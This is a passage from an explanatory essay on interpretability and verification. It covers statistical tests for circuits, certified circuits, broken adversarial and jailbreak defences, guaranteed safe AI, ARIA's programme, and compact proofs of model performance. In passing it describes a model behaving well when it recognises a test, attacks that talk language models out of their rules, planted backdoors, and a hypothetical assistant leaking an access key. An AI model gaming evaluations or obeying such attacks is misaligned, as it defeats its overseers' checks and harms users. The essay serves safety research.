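The hard-coded circuits pass the equivalence test by design, because their outputs are identical to the model's. The discovered circuits fail it badly. The indirect-object circuit came closest, beating the model on 24% of prompts, while the induction circuit did so on 3%. The docstring circuit's minimality result is uncertain. The main text counts it as a pass, but the appendix lists only the induction and hard-coded circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

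A circuit that fails these tests can still be informative. Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, in which the null hypothesis was that a circuit is no better than random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the model's size. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% of the model's size. So the discovered circuits had captured something real, but as descriptions of a mechanism they were incomplete or contained extra parts. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

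The researchers also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. When they removed activations by substituting those from an altered prompt, removing the circuit for the indirect-object or greater-than task did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. A claim that ablating a circuit destroys a behaviour therefore needs to specify the kind of ablation.

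### When the favoured hypothesis is the null

A circuit passes the three strict tests by not being rejected, which is a weakness because any test fails to reject if the sample is small enough. A careless researcher who tests few prompts therefore has a better chance of passing than a careful one who tests many. Suppose someone tests the indirect-object circuit for equivalence on only ten prompts. The test rejects only if the circuit wins on at most one prompt or at least nine, so a circuit whose true win rate is 24% would pass about 73% of the time.

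Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. This matters for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test on data from only 40 text sequences. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that did far better than the model on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass, despite behaving nothing like the model.

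Researchers can avoid the first problem by making the unwelcome hypothesis the null. To show equivalence, they would assume that the circuit wins on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts, and claim equivalence only if the data rejected this assumption. A small sample would then make equivalence harder to show. The easier tests and the random-network control already set up the null this way. Shi and colleagues also warn that people could run variants of a test until one gives the result they want. Pre-registration or a separate testing team would make this harder.

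### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even with a large sample and a well-chosen null hypothesis, a different explanation might also have passed the test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for circuits identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidates.

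One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers extracted every possible circuit, ran each one alone, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

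They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might implement it. To test a match, they patched the neuron, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked that the network and the algorithm gave the same answer. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed every check, including some for each algorithm.

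Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

Some of these explanations are less different than the counts suggest. For one example network, the paper lists two formulas for XOR: "A or B, but not both" and "not (both or neither)". The formulas are logically equivalent, and they assign the same neurons the same roles with true and false swapped. Other explanations do conflict, because they attribute the computation to different neurons. Méloux and colleagues also tried choosing the simplest explanation, but this didn't narrow the set to one.

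These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

Whether it matters depends on what the explanation is for. If researchers only want to predict or control behaviour on familiar prompts, any of the perfect circuits will do. But safety claims usually concern unfamiliar prompts, where explanations that gave the same predictions on the test data can give different ones. Suppose the shop's researchers find a circuit that copies the access key into the reply, ablate it, and see the leaks stop on every prompt they try. If the model has a second pathway that is inactive on those prompts, the ablation will look like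 a complete success, but the model will still leak the key when another prompt activates that pathway.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits and using more varied interventions, since each new kind of intervention can rule out explanations that the others couldn't tell apart. This is good advice for small networks, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose a second pathway.

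### Certifying that a circuit is stable

A simpler question is whether the same method finds the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* on three standard tasks and three small language models. They built 100 variants of each dataset by drawing examples from it at random, with repeats allowed, and used each variant to search for a circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

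That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a dataset drawn with repeats omits more than a third of the original examples. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated data and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. But changing the method had much larger effects. On the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, two settings of the same algorithm produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly more faithful.

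Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Circuits may be unstable simply because of too little data or crude approximations, which researchers could improve. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under this kind of resampling exceeds 0.8.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to build the circuit as well as to check it. The method starts with a concept dataset, such as photographs of crocodiles, and any existing algorithm for finding circuits. It deletes each example at random with a fixed probability, 60% by default for images, and runs the algorithm on what remains. After 1,000 repetitions, it estimates how often the algorithm includes each component. Components included more than 95% of the time go into the circuit, and those excluded more than 95% of the time stay out. The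 method abstains on the rest, which in practice also leaves them out.

This gives a guarantee about datasets nobody tried. Take two datasets that differ in one photograph. In 60% of the random deletions that photograph disappears, and the algorithm then works from the same data in both cases. The frequency with which it includes a component can therefore differ by at most 40 percentage points between the datasets. A component included 95% of the time with one dataset must be included at least 55% of the time with the other, which is still a majority. With deletion probability p and threshold τ, the same reasoning covers r changes to the dataset, where

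$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The default settings for images give r = 1, so the certificate covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. Higher deletion rates cover more changes, up to 59 in the paper's experiments, but need larger datasets.

Anani and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, as a guarantee that a certified component gets the same decision after the change, but the formula supports only the claim about the majority. Suppose the algorithm includes a component whenever at least one of six photographs remains after the deletions. This happens 95.3% of the time, so the method includes the component. Without one of the six, it happens 92.2% of the time, and the method abstains. The majority still favours inclusion, but the published circuit has changed.

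In the version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, certified circuits were smaller than those from the underlying algorithms and usually more accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% with about half as many components. Accuracy improved most on a set of unusually difficult photographs, from 60% to 94%. In GPT-2, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges with no loss of accuracy.

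The image results are harder to interpret than they look. On the difficult photographs, the full model was right only 7% of the time, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time doesn't reproduce what the model does. The accuracy measure also tests each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A good score may show that the circuit contains what the model needs to recognise a crocodile, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to recognise one, which an auditor would usually want to know.

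The certificate also covers changes to the data used to find the circuit, but not changes in the circuit's behaviour on new inputs. Other researchers have used solvers to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs, though so far only in small networks. Causal scrubbing and the tests of Shi and colleagues likewise apply to prompts chosen to represent a task. If the shop's researchers choose ordinary questions about orders, a circuit can pass all these tests without showing what the assistant does when a customer asks for the key in Welsh.

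## The case for ending in proof

The shop could add Welsh prompts to its tests, but a customer who wants the key can then try Basque or a cipher. A tester has to anticipate every kind of prompt that causes a leak, while an attacker needs only one kind that the tester missed and can keep looking after the tests end. People who want proofs about AI systems start from this asymmetry.

A low leak rate on ordinary customers' prompts offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. Anyone with a copy of the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a leak more likely and keep making them.

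The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for proof at length. It points out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months on it. Testing is even less reliable if someone has tampered with the model. An attacker can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, and can make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

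A capable model could also defeat the tests on its own by behaving well whenever it recognises one, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have done. A proof over a whole domain covers prompts from both tests and actual use, so the model could not defeat it by telling the two apart.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can support a quantitative claim. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The usual 95% upper bound would be about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a more serious problem themselves. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the test miles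 would then no longer resemble ordinary driving conditions.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The best evidence for this argument comes from image classifiers. In 2013 researchers found they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Over the following years many groups published defences, tested them against the attacks they knew about, and reported success.

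Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. Papernot and colleagues reported in 2016 that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to below 0.5%. A year later, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published new attacks that succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless. For example, a defence might round the pixel values first, so that a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attack then stalls and the defence looks strong, although the adversarial examples are still there.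 Athalye and colleagues got past this by ignoring the rounding when they calculated the gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

By 2020 most authors knew to design attacks specifically against their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 of the recent defences they selected. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues likewise got past 12 defences meant to keep language models from being talked out of their rules or following instructions hidden in text they read. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

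Some defences without a proof did survive. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, withstood the 2018 attacks. But the history shows that the tests in the original papers could not distinguish the defences that worked from those that didn't.

Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof. In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained a classifier of handwritten digits and proved that its error rate on the test images would stay below 5.8% under any attack, known or not yet invented, that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

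A later method, randomised smoothing, works on larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classified many copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added, and took the most common answer. Two images that differ slightly produce noisy copies that overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much between them. (*Certified Circuits* applies similar reasoning to datasets.) If a fraction p of the copies, more than half, gets the label "crocodile", the answer stays "crocodile" for every image within a distance of

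$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs at a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph, would move each colour value by about a third of a step on the usual 256-step scale. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a sample. The guarantees are narrow and don't cover attacks such as rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object, but a cleverer attack within their limits won't overturn them.

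### A network small enough to verify by hand

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier proves such claims. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The claim to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for every input.

Someone searching for a counterexample would start by trying inputs. The best of 1,000 random inputs typically gives y of about 0.97, and gradient ascent reaches 1, at (1, 0) or (0, 1). This shows that the maximum is at least 1, but no amount of searching can rule out an untried input where y is 1.6.

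Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound by computing the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, and each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose, so a verifier with no other method would return "unknown". The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs. It allows both to output 1 at once, which would require x₁ − x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

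Splitting the inputs into two cases solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. These cases cover every input, which proves that y ≤ 1 everywhere and hence that y ≤ 1.5. Because the search had already found an input where y = 1, the maximum is exactly 1.

### How working verifiers do it

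Some verifiers use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical constraints. To prove a claim, researchers have the solver search for a counterexample. Here the constraints would be that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, that y > 1.5, and that each neuron is either on (its output equals its input, which is at least 0) or off (its output is 0 and its input is at most 0).

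Two neurons give four on-off combinations, and the network is linear within each one, so the problem is easy. With the first neuron on and the second off, a counterexample needs x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, which is impossible. The reverse combination rules out a counterexample in the same way. With both on or both off, y is 0. The solver therefore reports that no counterexample exists, and the claim holds. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, the solver would have returned an input such as (1, 0).

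Katz and colleagues built an early solver of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017 and used it to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Reluplex postpones the decision about each neuron as long as possible, because the decisions for n neurons can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways.

Other verifiers rely on bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is the simplest version. A tighter one, CROWN, carries linear formulas instead of plain ranges. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose its output:

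$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad (0 \le \alpha \le 1)$$

Both neurons in the example have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two upper lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel because the formulas preserve what the neurons share, so this proves the claim without splitting. In larger networks, the lines leave some slack at every layer, and this slack adds up.

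Branch and bound combines splitting with bound propagation. The verifier computes a bound for the whole domain. If the bound is too loose to prove the claim, the verifier splits on whether one neuron is on or off, bounds each part separately, discards the parts where it can now prove the claim, and splits the rest again. Tight bounds let it discard most parts early.

α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, works this way. Its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines above. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on y. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons, the lines give

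$$y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)(x_1 - x_2)$$

With slopes of 1 and 0, the program can prove only that y ≥ −1, while equal slopes let it prove that y ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic also gives a lower bound of 0 here, so the example only shows how the method works. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting the slopes at any point without losing soundness.

The β values incorporate the splits into the linear formulas. In the part where x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂, but the smallest value of that expression over the whole square of inputs is −1. Because x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this part, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression's value. So y ≥ (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂), and β = 1 gives y ≥ 0. The verifier is fast because it can do these calculations for many parts at once on a graphics processor.

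Even if a verification method is sound in theory, the program that implements it may not be. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found counterexamples to the robustness results of a complete verifier, because its calculations didn't account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A bound on y covers only the numbers a network produces, but safety usually depends on their effects, such as whether a car hits someone. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose "guaranteed safe AI", which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

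For a self-driving car, the world model would include the car's other components, the weather, and how people nearby might behave. The specification would be a set of driving rules ranked by priority. Since the guarantee doesn't cover conditions outside the world model, the car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they failed, a backup system would take over and meet a smaller specification under weaker assumptions.

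The guarantee can also apply to a single output. If the verifier shows that a plan or program meets the specification, nobody needs to understand the network that wrote it. An untrusted AI can write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human actions and requiring the verifier to cover all of them, without assigning probabilities. This also works for attackers, who don't follow any distribution that the tester can fix in advance. Uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a property proved for all n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per day, a proof covering a year would give only about 69% confidence.

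The paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models start at level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data. A learned black-box simulator is level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics is level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. Specifications run from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. The shop's rule that no reply may contain the key would be level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties.

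The verifier's levels include many methods short of proof:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which are ad hoc at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomly generated from a template at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, using only outputs at level 4 and internal states as well at level 5 |
| 6–7 | Would eventually cover every input if it ran for ever, and at level 7 starts where failures seem most likely |
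| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can reduce to zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, but level 8 fits poorly with their argument about adversaries. If a search has covered 99.9% of possible inputs, a failure that arises by chance is unlikely, but an attacker can search the remaining 0.1%. Only levels 9 and 10 are enough against an attacker, and only if the world model covers everything the attacker might do. Whether anyone can write adequate world models and specifications for general-purpose AI is a separate dispute.

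### Tegmark's adding network

Max Tegmark of MIT, one of the paper's authors, has demonstrated on a small scale how to get from a trained network to a proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described how he and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps a running state, to add binary numbers correctly. They then used an automated method to extract the algorithm the network had learned as Python code. They rewrote the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly.

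The algorithm is the one taught in primary school. Working from the right, it adds the digits aₖ and bₖ to the carry cₖ, writes down a digit dₖ, and passes on a new carry:

$$a_k + b_k + c_k = d_k + 2c_{k+1}$$

A proof that this works for numbers of any length needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Let Aₖ, Bₖ and Dₖ be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs and the output. A suitable invariant is

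$$A_k + B_k = D_k + 2^k c_k$$

The invariant is true at the start because every term is 0. If it is true after k digits, multiplying the equation for the next digit by 2ᵏ and adding the result to the invariant gives the same statement for k + 1 digits. The invariant therefore holds for numbers far longer than any in the training data.

Training the network and extracting the code are discovery, because they yield only a hypothesis about what the network does. The Dafny step is proof, but only about the extracted code. Nobody proved that the network computes the same function as the code, and a network with finite precision could well go wrong on very long numbers. Tegmark's plan avoids this problem by running the verified code in place of the network. An error in the extraction then does no harm, because code that adds wrongly would fail Dafny's verification.

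Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition is an unusually favourable case because the specification existed before the network did, and any programmer could have written the code by hand. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), he and his colleagues tried the extraction method on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, and it succeeded on 32.

In the same talk Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without evidence of how often they cause side effects. The comparison supports measuring failure rates better than it supports requiring proofs, because drug companies estimate how often side effects occur by testing samples of patients in clinical trials.

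### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. David Dalrymple launched it in 2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", which would let it act only within verified limits. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

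ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it announced that it had stopped an £18 million strand for developing specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that successive frontier models had been better than he expected, so he now thought many of the required capabilities would arrive without ARIA's help. Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the £18 million moved to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems such as energy grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

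The programme runs until the end of 2027. One of its two current parts is an open-source toolkit for AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs that people can audit. Ammann expects that direct proofs will often be infeasible for systems such as a neural network controlling a power grid. She favours certificates that AI finds by search and that a small, trusted program checks.

For systems with random behaviour, one such certificate is a supermartingale, a function that gives every state a non-negative score. The score's expected value never rises as the system runs. If the starting state scores 0.01 and every unsafe state scores at least 1, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, the kind of sound bound level 9 requires. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an active project on these certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

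The other part applies formal verification to cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues that AI helps attackers and defenders about equally to find bugs, but defenders also need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a helicopter.

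Such work has been very expensive, but AI is getting better at it. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Another team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This property is useful, but a program that did no compression would also satisfy it.

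ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It asks teams applying under its rolling call for further proposals to state the threats and assumptions their proofs cover. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. This makes sense because a proof doesn't rule out attacks outside its assumptions, such as one that exploits a hardware fault.

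Most of these proofs will concern ordinary software and hardware, not the behaviour of language models. The project closest to AI safety aims to contain AI agents. If it succeeds, a proof about the container could establish limits on what an agent can do, even if nobody understands the agent.

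## The case for building proofs from discovered mechanisms

The verifiers described so far work from a network's weights and structure, with no account of what the network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such an account. Researchers first reverse-engineer a network by ordinary exploratory methods, then use the mechanism they think they have found to prove something about the whole network with far less calculation. On this view, the proof also measures how well the researchers understand the mechanism. A good understanding should allow a short proof of a strong claim, and anything they have missed will make the proof longer or the claim weaker.

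### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting weights, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

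Each model has a single layer with one attention head. The head gives each of the four numbers a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers. The model turns this into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. The last of the four numbers can also affect the output scores through a path that bypasses the head.

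The researchers studied one model closely and then confirmed their findings on the other 150. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. On the input 40, 10, 10, 39, the head gives the 40 about 77% of its attention, but on 40, 39, 39, 39 it gives the 40 only about 53%. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect on the output. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only about one input in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

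### From mechanism to theorem

All the theorems in the paper have the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,s(y, M(x))\,\big] \ge b$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, M(x) is the model's output and s is a scoring rule. The theorem is that the model's expected score on inputs from the distribution D is at least b. Any property someone can write as a score fits this template. Gross and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and made all inputs equally likely, so their b is a lower bound on accuracy.

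The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by people, that a certain program never returns a number higher than the accuracy of the model it examines, whatever the model's weights. The second is the record of running that program on one model, which serves as the certificate and gives the lower bound b. The argument is short compared with the record, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

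The general argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can only produce a low b, not a false theorem. A careless researcher therefore gets a worse result, whereas in the statistical tests for circuits carelessness can lead to a better one.

The explanation never covers everything in the network, so the program has to account for the rest. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whichever of their possible values would do the most damage. Ordinary ablation isn't enough for a proof, because a part that is harmless at its average value may still cause errors at a rare one. If the model still gives the right answer under pessimal ablation, it must also do so with the actual values. Otherwise, the program counts the input as an error, even though the unaltered model may well get it right.

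### What a shorter proof costs

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is true of every model.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input 5, 12, 40, 23 if it is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 12, 12, 40, 23, which contain the same largest and last numbers and at most one other. The program therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

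The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all the triples. Since the head attends little to numbers well below the largest, the program can group them and use the worst case for which one is present. It also uses the worst case for the direct path, without checking which last number goes with which maximum. The most simplified proof in the table, called quadratic, goes further by keeping only the main pattern in the attention scores and the direct path and bounding the rest.

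| Proof | Accuracy certified, on average | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without "mean+diff" | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic for attention scores and direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is how many numbers someone would still need to fully describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right. For brute force, this is one number for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs. For the cubic proof, it is about 16,000.

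The "mean+diff" step deals with a problem similar to the one interval arithmetic had with the two-neuron network. Suppose the program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but has only enough compute to vary two of the variables at a time. If it minimises f and g separately, it may use a different value of y in each. Let f be −y and g be y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The separate minima are −10 (at y = 10) and −1 (at y = 0), which add up to −11. But y cancels out in the sum, so the true minimum is −1.

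The remedy is to take the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), and move it into the first term:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,(f+g) \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\left(f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\right) + \min_{y,z}\left(g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\right)$$

In the example, the first minimum is now 0 and the second is −1, which gives the exact answer. The step works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z. The researchers knew from their study of the mechanism that several parts of the model behave like this. The step raised the accuracy they could certify from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

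Across 102 ways of constructing the proof, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and relied on more understanding of the model. Bounds also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. However, almost all the reduction in proof length comes from the early simplifications. The quadratic proof guarantees far less than the ordinary sub-cubic one but uses about as many operations, probably because the researchers never found a way to handle the copying step with less computation.

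The certified accuracy also depends on how well the researchers bound the leftovers. In one group of proofs that simplified only the direct path, a better bounding technique raised certified accuracy from 0.0003% to 63.3%. A low figure can therefore result from a poor technique as well as from poor understanding, which makes it a less reliable measure of understanding.

These proofs are mainly useful for testing whether an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour on all inputs, which sampling can't do. They have little value as information about accuracy, because anyone could run a model on 10,000 random inputs and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. They also don't yet offer much protection against an attacker. The cubic proof can't rule out errors on about 790,000 inputs, although a typical model is wrong on only about 13,000.

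This study gives less clear evidence on whether proofs also lead to new discoveries. Gross and colleagues argue that a compact proof can reveal facts about a model, such as how little its direct path depends on the last number, but they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Why small errors add up to an empty bound

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that small unexplained errors compound. A model's attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. When the researchers multiplied the matrices first and then approximated the result by its main pattern, the leftover error was small. Approximating each matrix separately would have required less computation, but it made the worst-case bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

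For example, suppose a network has three layers of 100 units, and every weight is +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Each input unit carries unexplained noise of +0.01 or −0.01. Each unit in the next layer adds up 100 contributions of size 0.001. Their signs are random, so most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01. The noise therefore stays at about 0.01 through all three layers.

A proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for all 100 contributions having the same sign. This bounds the noise at 0.1 after the first layer, 1 after the second and 10 after the third. If the right answer leads the next-best answer by 5, the actual noise almost never matters, but the proof can't certify a single input. Multiplying the three weight matrices together before bounding the noise would reduce the bound to about 0.08, because the cancellations would appear in the combined weights. However,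 this requires the long calculation that a compact proof is meant to avoid.

Understanding the main mechanism better doesn't solve this problem, because the noise isn't part of that mechanism. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up from layer to layer. If they are right, some true claims about networks have no compact proof of this kind, however well researchers understand the networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks but regards this work as a useful step towards alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest one alternative, which is to replace the worst-case bound with an estimate of the typical case.

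### Testing rival explanations of the same network

The strongest evidence that proofs can be used to grade explanations comes from a case in which researchers disagreed. The networks take two reorderings of five objects and predict the result of applying one after the other. The 120 possible reorderings form the symmetric group S₅, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such a network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it works more like a process of elimination. In their account, a typical neuron is inactive when the combined reordering moves a certain object to a certain place. When the neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer that would move the object there.

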